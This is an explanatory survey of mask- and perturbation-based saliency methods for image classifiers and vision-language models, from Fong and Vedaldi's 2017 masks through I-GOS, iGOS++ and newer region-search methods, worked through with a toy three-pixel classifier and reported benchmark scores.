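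Inpainting keeps the picture realistic, but it changes what the test measures. If the hole covers only part of the freight car, the inpainter draws more freight car, and the score hardly falls. The test then measures what a region adds to the information in its surroundings, which is useful to know but differs from the region's contribution to the output. Inpainters also fill some holes badly. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used their inpainter to fill in everything else, it added feathers and beaks to the background, because it had learned to complete a scene around a missing object rather than invent a scene for a given object. Inpainting is also slow. At the 0.2 seconds per image they report, filling all 4,356 positions of their sliding patch one by one would take nearly 15 minutes.

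Because no fill is neutral, some researchers use several. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covers the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in a robot's camera images, using several fills "because they remove different visual cues", and reports the average effect. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one fill, but it also hides any differences between the fills' effects, which would be useful to know.

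### The 2017 mask objective

Random masks spend most of their runs on coverings that turn out to be uninteresting. Fong and Vedaldi instead search for one good mask by gradient descent. Their method looks for the mask m that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · Σ_i (1 − m_i) + λ₂ · Σ_i |∇m_i|^β + average over small shifts of f_c(covered image)

The last term is the class score, here the softmax probability of class c for the covered image. Minimising it pushes the mask to cover whatever the network needs to recognise the class. On its own, this term would allow the mask to cover everything, so the first term adds a penalty for the area covered. With their setting of λ₁ = 0.0001, covering one cell of the mask completely adds 0.0001 to the sum. Leaving aside the effect on smoothness, covering a cell therefore lowers the sum only if it reduces the probability by more than 0.0001.

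The middle term is a version of total variation. ∇m_i stands for the differences between a mask value and its neighbours, so the term penalises ragged masks and isolated specks. Fong and Vedaldi set the exponent β to 3, which favours soft edges. If the mask drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, the term is 1³ = 1, but if it drops in two steps of 0.5, the term is 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25. With β = 1, the term would be 1 in both cases.

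The mask is a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values. At every step, the program enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels, smooths it, uses it to cover the image and computes the class score. It also shifts the image by a few pixels at random, which is why the last term is an average. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the whole sum with respect to each of the 784 mask values, and the optimiser uses these derivatives to adjust the values. Fong and Vedaldi repeat this 300 times.

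Each step is closely related to the gradient maps of the previous section. With a fixed baseline image and a mask of full resolution, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂m_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂(covered pixel i)

where x is the image and x′ the baseline. If nothing is covered yet and the baseline is zero, this is gradient times input. The optimiser then moves the mask a little and computes the gradient again for the new, partly covered image, so it can respond to changes in the slope that a single gradient map cannot show.

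Fong and Vedaldi print the width of the blur as σ₀ · m, where m is the mask value and σ₀ is the maximum width (they use 10 pixels). This would blur the image most where the mask is 1. The width should be σ₀ · (1 − m) to agree with the rest of their paper and with the convention that 1 keeps a pixel.

### Where gradient descent can stop

Because the optimiser follows the local slope, saturation can still mislead it. Suppose the three-pixel classifier has a penalty of 0.2 for each pixel removed and no smoothness term. The quantity to minimise is then

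J = min(m1 + m2, 1) + 0.5·m3 + 0.2·(3 − m1 − m2 − m3)

The search starts at m = (1, 1, 1), where J = 1.5. Reducing m3 lowers the output at a rate of 0.5 and adds to the penalty at a rate of 0.2, so gradient descent covers pixel 3. Reducing m1 or m2 slightly leaves the output unchanged and only adds to the penalty, so both stay at 1. The search stops at (1, 1, 0), where J = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Covering all three pixels would have given J = 0 + 0.6 = 0.6.

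To get from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0), the optimiser would first have to increase J. If m1 and m2 decrease together, J rises to 1.4 when both reach 0.5 and only then begins to fall. Starting from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) avoids this rise, and gradient descent goes straight to (0, 0, 0).

Fong and Vedaldi similarly begin with a circle in the middle of the picture, just large enough to bring the score 99% of the way down to that of a fully blurred image. The optimiser therefore starts with the evidence already hidden and uncovers what it can. This works well if the object is near the centre, as it often is in ImageNet. I-GOS, a later method, deals with the problem by using integrated gradients to choose the direction of each step.

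### Deleting evidence and preserving it

The objective above plays what Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game, which is to cover as little as possible while making the score collapse. The preservation game is to keep as little as possible while holding the score up. For that, the penalty applies to the area kept, and the class score enters with a minus sign:

λ · Σ_i m_i − f_c(covered image)

The two games can highlight different pixels in the same image. A mask must cover both pixels 1 and 2 to delete the 1.0 that comes from them, but it can preserve that 1.0 by keeping just one of them. The masks (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both retain the full output of 1.5, so an optimiser could return either. A preservation mask that leaves out pixel 2 therefore shows only that pixel 2 isn't needed when pixel 1 is present, not that it has no effect on the network's output.

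Anyone can check either kind of mask by running the network on the covered image. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a picture of a truck in which another attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper. Covering a box around the bumper raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a box chosen from their own mask reduced it substantially. They also found that the mask for a plate labelled "chocolate sauce" covered the spoon. According to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022), ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce often contain spoons, so the classifier had presumably learned to treat the spoon as evidence.

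### Adversarial masks

A mask can also lower the score without removing the evidence. Certain patterns that almost never occur in photographs make neural networks misclassify images, and an optimiser that is free to set every pixel of a mask is likely to find one. When Fong and Vedaldi ran their search with weak safeguards, the mask for a picture of a cup had intricate swirls along the rim. In another picture, the mask left a pole in place but added sharp-edged marks to the sky. The network no longer classified either picture correctly.

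A small change to the three-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose we subtract |x1 − x2| from its output, and that pixels 1 and 2 have the same brightness in every natural image. The new term is then zero for all natural images, so no test on them would reveal it. Covering pixel 1 alone used to have no effect, but now it creates a contrast with pixel 2 and lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, the same drop as covering both pixels. An optimiser penalised for each pixel it removes will therefore create the contrast rather than cover both, because removing one pixel incurs a smaller penalty.

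An adversarial mask is accurate about the network in one respect, since it really does lower the score. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts are informative. But anyone who reads the mask as a map of the evidence in the original picture will be misled, because the pattern that lowered the score wasn't in that picture.

The safeguards in the 2017 objective all make such patterns harder to form. Blur cannot introduce sharp colour contrasts the way grey or noise can. A coarse grid has 784 values to adjust instead of 50,176, and the total variation term penalises intricate shapes. In the modified example, a grid that gave pixels 1 and 2 a single shared value could not create the contrast. The random shifts help because a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the image stops working when the image moves.

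These measures can't guarantee that a mask shows what the network relies on, and they limit the detail it can show. Each cell of the 28-by-28 grid is eight pixels wide, so a mask can't isolate a thin wire or a whisker even if the network relies on it. Applying the finished mask with a different fill is a useful extra check. If the mask covers real evidence, the score should fall with both grey and blur. If the drop came from edges created by the grey fill, it should be much smaller with blur.

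### Fixing the area instead of the penalty

The penalties are also hard to weigh against the class score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness are not in comparable units. Changing λ₁ or λ₂ gives a different mask, and the objective provides no way to judge which mask is better.

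In the three-pixel deletion game, no penalty singles out the mask that covers only pixels 1 and 2. The best mask covers everything when the penalty is below 0.5 per pixel and nothing when it is above 0.5, and several masks tie at exactly 0.5. Fixing the mask's size at two pixels does single out that mask, because covering pixels 1 and 2 reduces the output to 0.5, while covering any other pair leaves it at 1.0.

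Fong and colleagues therefore fix the fraction a of the image that the mask keeps, and look for the smooth mask of exactly that area with the highest class score. They repeat the search for several areas, from 5% to 80%, and report the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold, normally the score of the whole image. They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation. For the three-pixel image, the best score is 1.0 with one pixel kept and 1.5 with two, so (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are both extremal.

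To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, with as many ones as there are pixels to keep. Take a mask of (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) that should keep two pixels. Sorted, it becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.9), the target is (0, 1, 1), and the sum of the squared differences is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. The optimisation penalises this sum heavily, which also pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. To keep the mask smooth, the program builds it from soft-edged discs, which cannot form sharp details.

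In a picture of a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the full image. Covering only the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Scores above the original's slightly complicate the idea of preservation. They may mean that the rest of the picture contained evidence against "porcupine", or that the blurred surroundings raised the score.

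Fong and colleagues' method needs no weights to balance one penalty against another, but someone still has to choose the strength of the blur, the size of the discs, the list of areas and the threshold. Their claim that it removes all the tunable settings from the optimisation is therefore too strong. Under their definition, no smaller mask would do, but this holds only if the optimiser has found the best mask for every area. Gradient descent can't guarantee that, for the reason the 0.2-penalty example showed. The search is also longer, taking 1,600 steps for each area, or 9,600 for the six areas they used, compared with 300 for the 2017 method.

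### Networks that produce masks

Another way to save time is to train a second network to produce the mask. Dabkowski and Gal introduced this approach in 2017, and Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested many versions of it in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. The second network, or masker, receives the classifier's internal activity for an image and outputs a mask in one pass. It learns from many images to minimise the same kind of objective that Fong and Vedaldi minimise separately for each image. Phang and colleagues got the best results by combining both games, so that the kept part of the image should let the classifier recognise the object and the rest should leave it as uncertain as possible. When they trained the masker on just ten images per class, the error in locating objects rose by only 0.7 percentage points.

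A masker can also learn adversarial tricks. When Phang and colleagues trained theirs only to remove evidence from one fixed classifier, it did very badly. Training it against a changing pool of classifiers helped, because a trick that fools one classifier may not fool another. But they point out that the mask then marks regions that some classifier might use, and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. They also judged masks mainly by how well they matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects, so the better masks were more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. However the masker is trained, its mask for an image is a prediction, and the way to check it is still to run the classifier on the covered image.

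### Deletion and insertion scores

Masks can also test maps made by other methods. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for this, and both use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. To compute the deletion score, one covers all the pixels, starting with the top-ranked, and plots the class probability against the fraction covered. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better because a good ranking should make the probability collapse early. For the insertion score, one starts from a baseline image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, in which case a higher area is better.

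For the three-pixel classifier, take class A with logit f and class B with a logit fixed at 0, so that outputs of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.82, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.50. Suppose a map ranks the pixels in the order 1, 2, 3. Covering them in that order from the white image gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.50. Joining these four points with straight lines and measuring the area gives

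(0.82/2 + 0.82 + 0.62 + 0.50/2) / 3 = 0.70

Pixels 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so there are only three rankings to compare:

| Ranking | Probability as pixels are covered | Deletion score | Probability as pixels are restored | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.73, 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.74 |
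| 3, 1, 2 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50, 0.62, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.70 |

The ranking 1, 3, 2 has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. During insertion, restoring pixel 1 makes pixel 2 redundant, so pixel 3 should come next. But during deletion, covering pixel 1 has no effect until pixel 2 is covered too, so those two should be next to each other in the ranking. A map that gives only one ranking therefore can't have the best score on both. The deletion and preservation games produce different masks for the same reason.

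Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the two scores. For insertion, they begin with a blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels on a plain background can create a misleading shape, such as an oval that might look like a balloon. For deletion, they set the removed pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from what surrounds it. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) applies similar masking and insertion tests to robot policies, but measures the change in the robot's action instead of the class probability.

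On ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677, and a sliding patch had 0.142 and 0.662. RISE had the best result on both measures, but the deletion test suits it particularly well because RISE builds its maps by setting regions to zero and recording the class probability, which is also how the deletion score is computed.

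## Steering mask optimisation with integrated gradients

The 2017 mask search can get stuck because it follows only the local slope of the class score. But we already know where that score is lowest, since a mask of all zeros turns the picture into the baseline image, and a good baseline gives the class a score near zero. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) use this to steer the search. Their method, I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency), minimises essentially the same sum as Fong and Vedaldi's, but replaces the gradient of the class score with an average of gradients taken along the path to the baseline.

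### One step of I-GOS

The search starts from a mask of ones, which covers nothing. At each step, the program makes about 20 scaled copies of the current mask m, from m/20 up to m itself. Since 1 keeps a pixel, scaling the mask down fades the whole picture towards the baseline. For each copy, the program adds fresh random noise to the image, applies the scaled mask and computes the gradient of the class score f. It then takes the average:

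averaged gradient = (1/20) · Σ_s ∇f(image under mask (s/20) · m), for s = 1 to 20

This resembles the average in integrated gradients, except that the path ends at the current, partly covered image and the program recomputes the average after every step.

The area and roughness penalties keep their ordinary gradients, because the all-zero mask is a good target only for the class score and gives the largest possible area penalty. The program adds these gradients to the averaged one, moves the mask in the direction opposite to their sum, and clips values outside the range 0 to 1. It usually does this 10 to 20 times.

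A line search decides how far to move. It tries a large step first, accepts it if the sum J being minimised falls by enough, and otherwise shrinks the step and tries again. "Enough" means

J(new mask) − J(m) ≤ −0.0001 · step size · (length of the total gradient)²

If no step passes before the size reaches a fixed minimum, the program takes the minimum step anyway.

### Getting past the rise

In the three-pixel example with a penalty of 0.2 per removed pixel, plain gradient descent stopped at (1, 1, 0), where J = 1.2, and missed (0, 0, 0), where J = 0.6. I-GOS starts at the same full mask. Its faded copies lie on the black-to-white line used earlier for integrated gradients, so the slopes again average about 0.5 for every pixel. Subtracting the 0.2 penalty from each leaves a total gradient of about (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so I-GOS reduces all three mask values at once.

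| Step size | New mask | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1.50 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 1.53 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.36 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0) after clipping | 0.60 |

A step of 4 reaches the best mask, (0, 0, 0), immediately, but a step of 1 or less makes J worse. A line search that started at 1 would therefore reject every step it tried and move only by its minimum step size. This is why Qi and colleagues recommend a large starting step and require only a tiny improvement. A fixed step of 1 with no acceptance test would also reach (0, 0, 0), after four steps, because it would keep going even when J got worse.

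The result depends on whether the slopes are scaled before they are averaged. The calculation above uses the unscaled slope at each faded copy, as Qi and colleagues do in a proof about quadratic functions. The averages for pixels 1 and 2 then add up to about 1.0, which is how much covering both would lower the score. But their formula for the algorithm differentiates with respect to the unscaled mask, which by the chain rule multiplies each copy's slope by s/20. This shrinks the averages for pixels 1 and 2 to about 0.125, which is less than the penalty, so the search would stop at (1, 1, 0) again.

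The second version, which minimises the score for several faded copies at once, matches the description of I-GOS in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same group. In the example, this version escapes the trap only if the penalty is below about 0.125, whereas plain gradient descent from the full mask fails at any positive penalty. Averaging makes this kind of trap less likely, by an amount that depends on the weighting.

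### Why there is no convergence proof

For a smooth function, a small enough step against the gradient always lowers the function, and convergence proofs rely on this. The total gradient in I-GOS is not the gradient of J, since it combines an averaged gradient for one part of J with ordinary gradients for the rest, so moving against it can raise J. In the example, J's true gradient at the start is (−0.2, −0.2, 0.3), and its inner product with the total gradient is −0.06 − 0.06 + 0.09 = −0.03. Because this is negative, J rises at first, as the table shows. The line search doesn't guarantee that J will fall either, because its acceptance test uses the total gradient where the standard test would use the true one.

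Qi and colleagues say they cannot prove convergence for functions with many local minima. They do prove that for a quadratic function whose minimum is at the baseline, the averaged gradient with 20 copies is the ordinary gradient times 21/40, so it points the same way. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a function has no other local minima where the search could get stuck. In practice they never saw the search diverge, though it sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

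### How much the steering helps

Qi and colleagues tested I-GOS on 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. These are the scores for VGG19, an image classifier with 19 layers, using maps of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| Plain mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 0.0482 | 0.4158 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0663 | 0.2551 |
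| RISE | 0.1082 | 0.5139 |

I-GOS also had the best scores on ResNet50, with 0.0420 for deletion and 0.5846 for insertion. Its deletion scores are unsurprising, because it searches for masks that make the class score collapse. Its insertion scores are more informative, because insertion is not part of what it minimises, but its insertion lead over RISE on VGG19 is very small.

The most direct evidence that steering helps is the final value of the sum that I-GOS and the plain mask both minimise. Qi and colleagues compared these values at three penalty strengths, with masks of 28 by 28 values. I-GOS ended lower each time, at 0.22 against 0.33, 0.37 against 0.49 and 0.61 against 0.68. The plain search evidently missed better masks, and this result doesn't depend on deletion or insertion scores. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging the gradients from that of the line search,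 but a version of I-GOS with a fixed step still did much better than the plain mask on insertion (0.5024).

These scores are only comparable within one study. Qi and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.5637 for RISE on ResNet50, far below the 0.727 Petsiuk and colleagues found, partly because they used a stronger blur as the baseline for both tests. They had found that the milder blur sometimes left the network with some confidence in the class. Mask resolution also affects the scores. I-GOS had a higher insertion score (0.6387) with masks of 14 by 14 values, but each restored cell in a coarse mask brings back a larger connected piece of the picture, so the higher score doesn't mean the coarse masks were better.

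I-GOS was also faster than the plain mask and RISE. It took 6.07 seconds to make a full-resolution map for ResNet50 on a single graphics card, compared with 17.03 for the plain mask and 61.77 for RISE. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM took less than a second. The I-GOS search needed 13 steps on average. At 20 copies per step, that is about 260 gradient computations plus the trials of the line search, whereas Qi and colleagues allowed the plain mask up to 500 steps.

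### Keeping the masks from cheating

A better optimiser is also better at finding adversarial masks. I-GOS keeps the blurred baseline and the total variation penalty of the 2017 method and adds the fresh noise. Removing one ingredient at a time gave these results for VGG19 at full resolution:

| Version | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| Without total variation | 0.0308 | 0.3712 |
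| Without noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 |
| With a fixed step size | 0.0393 | 0.5024 |

Without total variation, the deletion score improved slightly but the insertion score fell sharply. One would expect this from adversarial masks, because the network still doesn't recognise the object when the test restores the pixels they marked.

The modified three-pixel classifier, with the extra term −|x1 − x2|, shows how noise can help. Suppose the search has made the mask value slightly lower for pixel 1 than for pixel 2. Without noise, the slope in every faded copy pushes the search to widen the gap, because contrast lowers the score. If the noise is larger than the gap, pixel 1 comes out brighter in roughly half of the copies, and most of the push towards contrast cancels out. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, the I-GOS map with noise covered the whole legs. Qi and colleagues suspect that the noiseless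 version merely broke each leg somewhere, which may have been enough to reduce the network's confidence.

Noise probably does more than block adversarial masks, since removing it also made the deletion score worse. It hardly mattered for 28 by 28 masks (the insertion score was 0.5701 with noise and 0.5634 without), presumably because such coarse masks can contain few fine patterns.

Qi and colleagues also ran I-GOS on pictures that an attacker had altered slightly to make VGG19 give a wrong label. Restoring a small part of an original picture was often enough for the network to give the correct label with high confidence, but almost all of an altered picture had to be restored before it gave the wrong label. The attack apparently relied on changes spread over the whole picture, and I-GOS did not misleadingly attribute the wrong label to a small region.

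The I-GOS paper acknowledges that the method usually works badly when the network gives the class a probability below 0.01 or when its prediction is wrong. Low probabilities are presumably a problem because the search has little to gain. If the class score starts at 0.01, hiding the whole object lowers the objective by at most 0.01, which the penalties can easily outweigh. Poor performance on wrong predictions is the more serious limitation, because people most often want explanations for errors. In one failure shown in the paper, the insertion curve stayed flat until nearly all the pixels had been restored.

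### iGOS++: deletion and insertion together

The group later concluded that I-GOS still tends to find adversarial masks, especially at high resolution. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, its masks break up the important features without covering all of them, so the marked pixels alone don't produce a confident prediction. The remedy in *iGOS++* (2020), by Khorram, Lawson and Li, is to optimise insertion as well as deletion. In the notation of Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), who build on the method in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, iGOS++ minimises

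f(m_x) − f(1 − m_y) + f(m) − f(1 − m) + penalties on m, with m = m_x · m_y

Here f(m) is the class score of the image under mask m. The deletion mask m_x should cover the pixels the network needs, so f(m_x) should be low. The insertion mask m_y is tested in reverse. Its complement 1 − m_y reveals only the pixels that m_y covers, and f(1 − m_y) should be high. The final mask m is the pixel-by-pixel product of m_x and m_y, so it covers a pixel if either mask does. It must also pass both tests itself.

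The effect is easiest to see when both tests use the same mask. In the modified three-pixel classifier, the adversarial mask (0, 1, 0) exploits the contrast between pixels 1 and 2. Counting only deletion and the penalty of 0.2 per pixel, its sum is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.6 for covering everything. For insertion, revealing only pixels 1 and 3 gives a score of 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, while revealing all three gives 1.5. Subtracting these scores from the earlier sums reverses the order, with −0.1 for the adversarial mask and −0.9 for covering everything.

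The insertion term also helps with saturation. With the full mask in the original example, 1 − m reveals nothing, so the insertion test starts from the baseline, where pixels 1 and 2 both have a slope of 1. Even plain gradient descent then begins to cover them. Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning applies because a feature that is saturated in the full image may not be saturated in the blurred one.

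iGOS++ also changes the smoothness penalty. Its bilateral total variation multiplies each difference between neighbouring mask values by a factor that shrinks as the colours of the two pixels differ more. A mask may therefore change abruptly at the edge of an object, but it pays for changing in the middle of an evenly coloured surface.

The retrospective reports that the insertion score rose from 66% with I-GOS to 73% with iGOS++ for masks of 7 by 7 values, and from 59% to 72% at the two finer resolutions, 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. Part of this gain arises because iGOS++ directly optimises what insertion measures. The finer masks are still useful in practice: one led the group to discover that a chest X-ray classifier was using printed characters, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse map had highlighted only the chest.

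Better optimisation can't help if the answer needs more than one mask. The retrospective describes a beam search, which tracks several promising masks at once, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures divided into 7 by 7 patches. It looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. For about 80% of the pictures, a fifth of the area was enough, and the beam search found small sets more reliably than I-GOS did. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. These sets are alternative answers, like (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in the three-pixel example, and a single map can hide all but one of them.

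### From a class score to a written answer

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it has no single class score for a mask to lower. Xing and colleagues first have to construct one. Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens would not work well, because many tokens hardly depend on the picture. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 is given a painting and answers that it was created by Leonardo da Vinci. The words "was" and "by" follow from grammar, and once the first piece of "Leonardo" is in place, the rest of the name follows almost automatically.

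They therefore compare each token's probability with the picture and with a fully blurred version, keeping the question and the preceding words of the answer fixed:

log-likelihood ratio of token t = log P(token t | picture) − log P(token t | blurred picture)

A token whose probability falls from 0.8 with the picture to 0.1 with the blurred version gets log 8, or about 2.1, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.98 gets about 0.01. The method keeps the tokens above a threshold and sums their log-probabilities to get the score f. It always leaves out the first token, which often determines the structure of the sentence. Feeding the finished answer back in as part of the prompt gives all the token probabilities in one run, so selecting the tokens takes only one run with the picture and one with the blurred version.

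The mask search then minimises

f(m) − f(1 − m) + λ₁ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ · e^(−γt) · ‖1 − m‖₂ + λ₃ · bilateral total variation

where t is now the step number. Xing and colleagues use one mask for deletion and insertion instead of the two in iGOS++. Separate masks scored slightly better on most measures, but they took 19.1 seconds per answer against 7.4. The term with λ₂ is new. It is a smooth, convex penalty on the covered area that makes the problem easier at the start and then fades away, an approach called graduated non-convexity. With their decay rate of 0.2, only about 14% of it remains after ten steps.

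The gain from this fading penalty is modest. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about easily confused pictures, it improved the deletion score from 0.381 to 0.366 and the insertion score from 0.794 to 0.811. On two other question sets the scores barely changed, and making the penalty's weight ten times larger made them much worse on all three sets. Compared with using the probability of the whole answer, choosing tokens clearly helped on MMVP but made some scores slightly worse elsewhere.

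Some models combine several vision encoders, or cut the picture into crops at different resolutions. Xing and colleagues apply the mask to the picture before these steps, and they rewrote the cropping step so that gradients can pass through it. They therefore never have to translate positions in an internal layer back into pixels to make a map. They tested three models on only the 35% of MMVP questions where blurring the picture clearly changed the probability of the answer. The scores below come from those questions, with 0 standing for the blurred picture and 1 for the original. T-MM and IIA are attribution methods for transformers, and neither works on Cambrian because some of its encoders aren't transformers.

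| Deletion / insertion on MMVP | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Cambrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.305 / 0.778 | 0.375 / 0.657 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.416 / 0.513 |
| T-MM | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.528 / 0.589 | not applicable |
| IIA | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.576 / 0.551 | not applicable |

The mask method scored best throughout, but it had an advantage because it optimises versions of both measures, while the other methods optimise neither. IIA still scored nearly as well on LLaVA-1.5.

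### Correct answers from the wrong place

Xing and colleagues used the maps to test whether a correct answer means that the model relied on the right part of the picture. For 100 questions, they judged whether each model's answer was correct and whether the highlighted region made sense to a person. The two judgements often disagreed. On spatial and reasoning questions, models frequently gave wrong answers although the map highlighted the relevant region. On counting questions, LLaVA-1.5 sometimes answered correctly while its map highlighted something irrelevant, and Cambrian did well although its maps often made no sense to a person.

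If the maps are right, a benchmark that counts only correct answers will overrate these models, because answers based on irrelevant regions may be wrong in other scenes. But a map may also look odd because the search found just one of several sufficient regions, or a mask that is still partly adversarial. A more decisive test would be to cover the objects to be counted and check whether the answer changes. The study of leopard pictures did something similar when it blanked the border that its maps had highlighted. The models' maps overlapped by only about 1% with maps of where people looked when answering similar questions, and the rank correlation was about −0.2. This comparison can't replace the covering test, because a model can be right for reasons that people don't use.

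They also compared models of different sizes. The choice of vision encoder had a statistically significant effect on the maps (p = 0.0008), but the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121). Their conclusion that scale makes no essential difference is stronger than the second result supports, because a p-value of 0.121 is also compatible with a moderate effect that the test was too small to detect.

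The method cannot work if the answer is about as likely without the picture. This was the case for 25.3% of the MMVP questions, where blurring the picture lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%.

### Search without gradients

Newer methods mostly search over a small number of image regions instead of using gradients. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called EAGLE. It divides the image into patches of similar colour and ranks them greedily, each time adding the patch that most improves a combined deletion and insertion score. Ranking n patches takes n(n + 1)/2 trials, or 2,080 for 64 patches.

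Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with the method of Xing and colleagues on captions generated by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. EAGLE had an insertion score of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the other method, and a deletion score of 0.46, compared with 0.51. It used 18 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 97 because it never runs a backward pass, but it took 436 seconds per caption instead of 63.

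They also criticise the log-likelihood ratio because it compares a token's probability only at the start and end of revealing a picture. The probability can rise and then fall again in between, so the ratio can miss a token that depends strongly on the picture. EAGLE instead measures how the probability varies as the patches return one by one.

Greedy search has its own version of the local-slope problem. It judges each patch by what it adds now, so it can overlook patches that matter only in combination. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TRACE, a method that fixes the number of patches, samples many masks of that size, keeps the best-scoring ones and makes their patches more likely to be sampled in the next round. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, greedy search starting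 from a TRACE mask had an insertion score of 0.9353 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.9305 for greedy search alone and 0.7754 for iGOS++. Nearly all of the improvement over iGOS++ came from searching over patches rather than from the better start.

Gu and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by showing the model only part of the picture. A single TRACE mask corrected 94.44% of 270 errors in an average of 15.8 seconds, while iGOS++, which could try a series of masks, corrected 72.59% in 22.0 seconds. This is impressive as a repair but weaker as an explanation, because the search looks for whatever makes the model give the correct answer. Its success shows that such a mask usually exists, but not why the model was wrong about the full picture.

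The method in *AnswerMap* (2026), like RISE, needs only output probabilities. It cuts the picture into eight rows and eight columns and gives the model each strip alone, with a yes-or-no question about whether the thing in question is in it. The score of a cell is the "yes" probability of its row times that of its column, so a map of 64 cells takes 16 runs. On a set of questions about text in pictures, greying out the top eight cells changed 53% of the correct answers, compared with 49% for the top cells from a sliding patch and 8% for eight random cells. *AnswerMap* describes the method of Xing and colleagues as the most similar to its own but doesn't compare scores with it. Because the method multiplies rows by columns, two dogs in opposite corners of a picture would give all four corners high scores.

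Token selection is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The log-likelihood ratio holds the earlier text fixed, so if the reasoning already contains the answer, the final tokens stay likely even when the picture is blurred. For such cases, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows contributions through the reasoning back to the picture and the prompt. It also finds that scoring image and text tokens together can rank the visual evidence too low, so it recalibrates the scores between the two.

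## Why maps from the same model change

Two nearly identical images can have very different gradient maps under the same model. Suppose pixel 1 of the three-pixel classifier is 0.49 and pixel 2 is 0.50. Their sum is 0.99, just below 1, where the first term stops growing, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). Brightening pixel 1 to 0.51 takes the sum past 1. The output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 0, 0.5). Dividing each map by its largest value gives (1, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1), so pixel 3 looks twice as bright in the second map although its derivative is the same.

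A point where the slope jumps like this is called a kink, and every ReLU has one where its input is zero. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so crossing a kink hardly changes it, but the derivatives can jump by any amount. Integrated gradients are steadier in this example because they average over the whole path from the baseline. With a black baseline, the scores for pixels 1 and 2 change from 0.49 and 0.50 to about 0.505 and 0.495.

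### How depth multiplies the kinks

The gradient of a real network changes whenever any of its many thousands of ReLUs switches on or off. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how these changes build up with depth. They made untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from each input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

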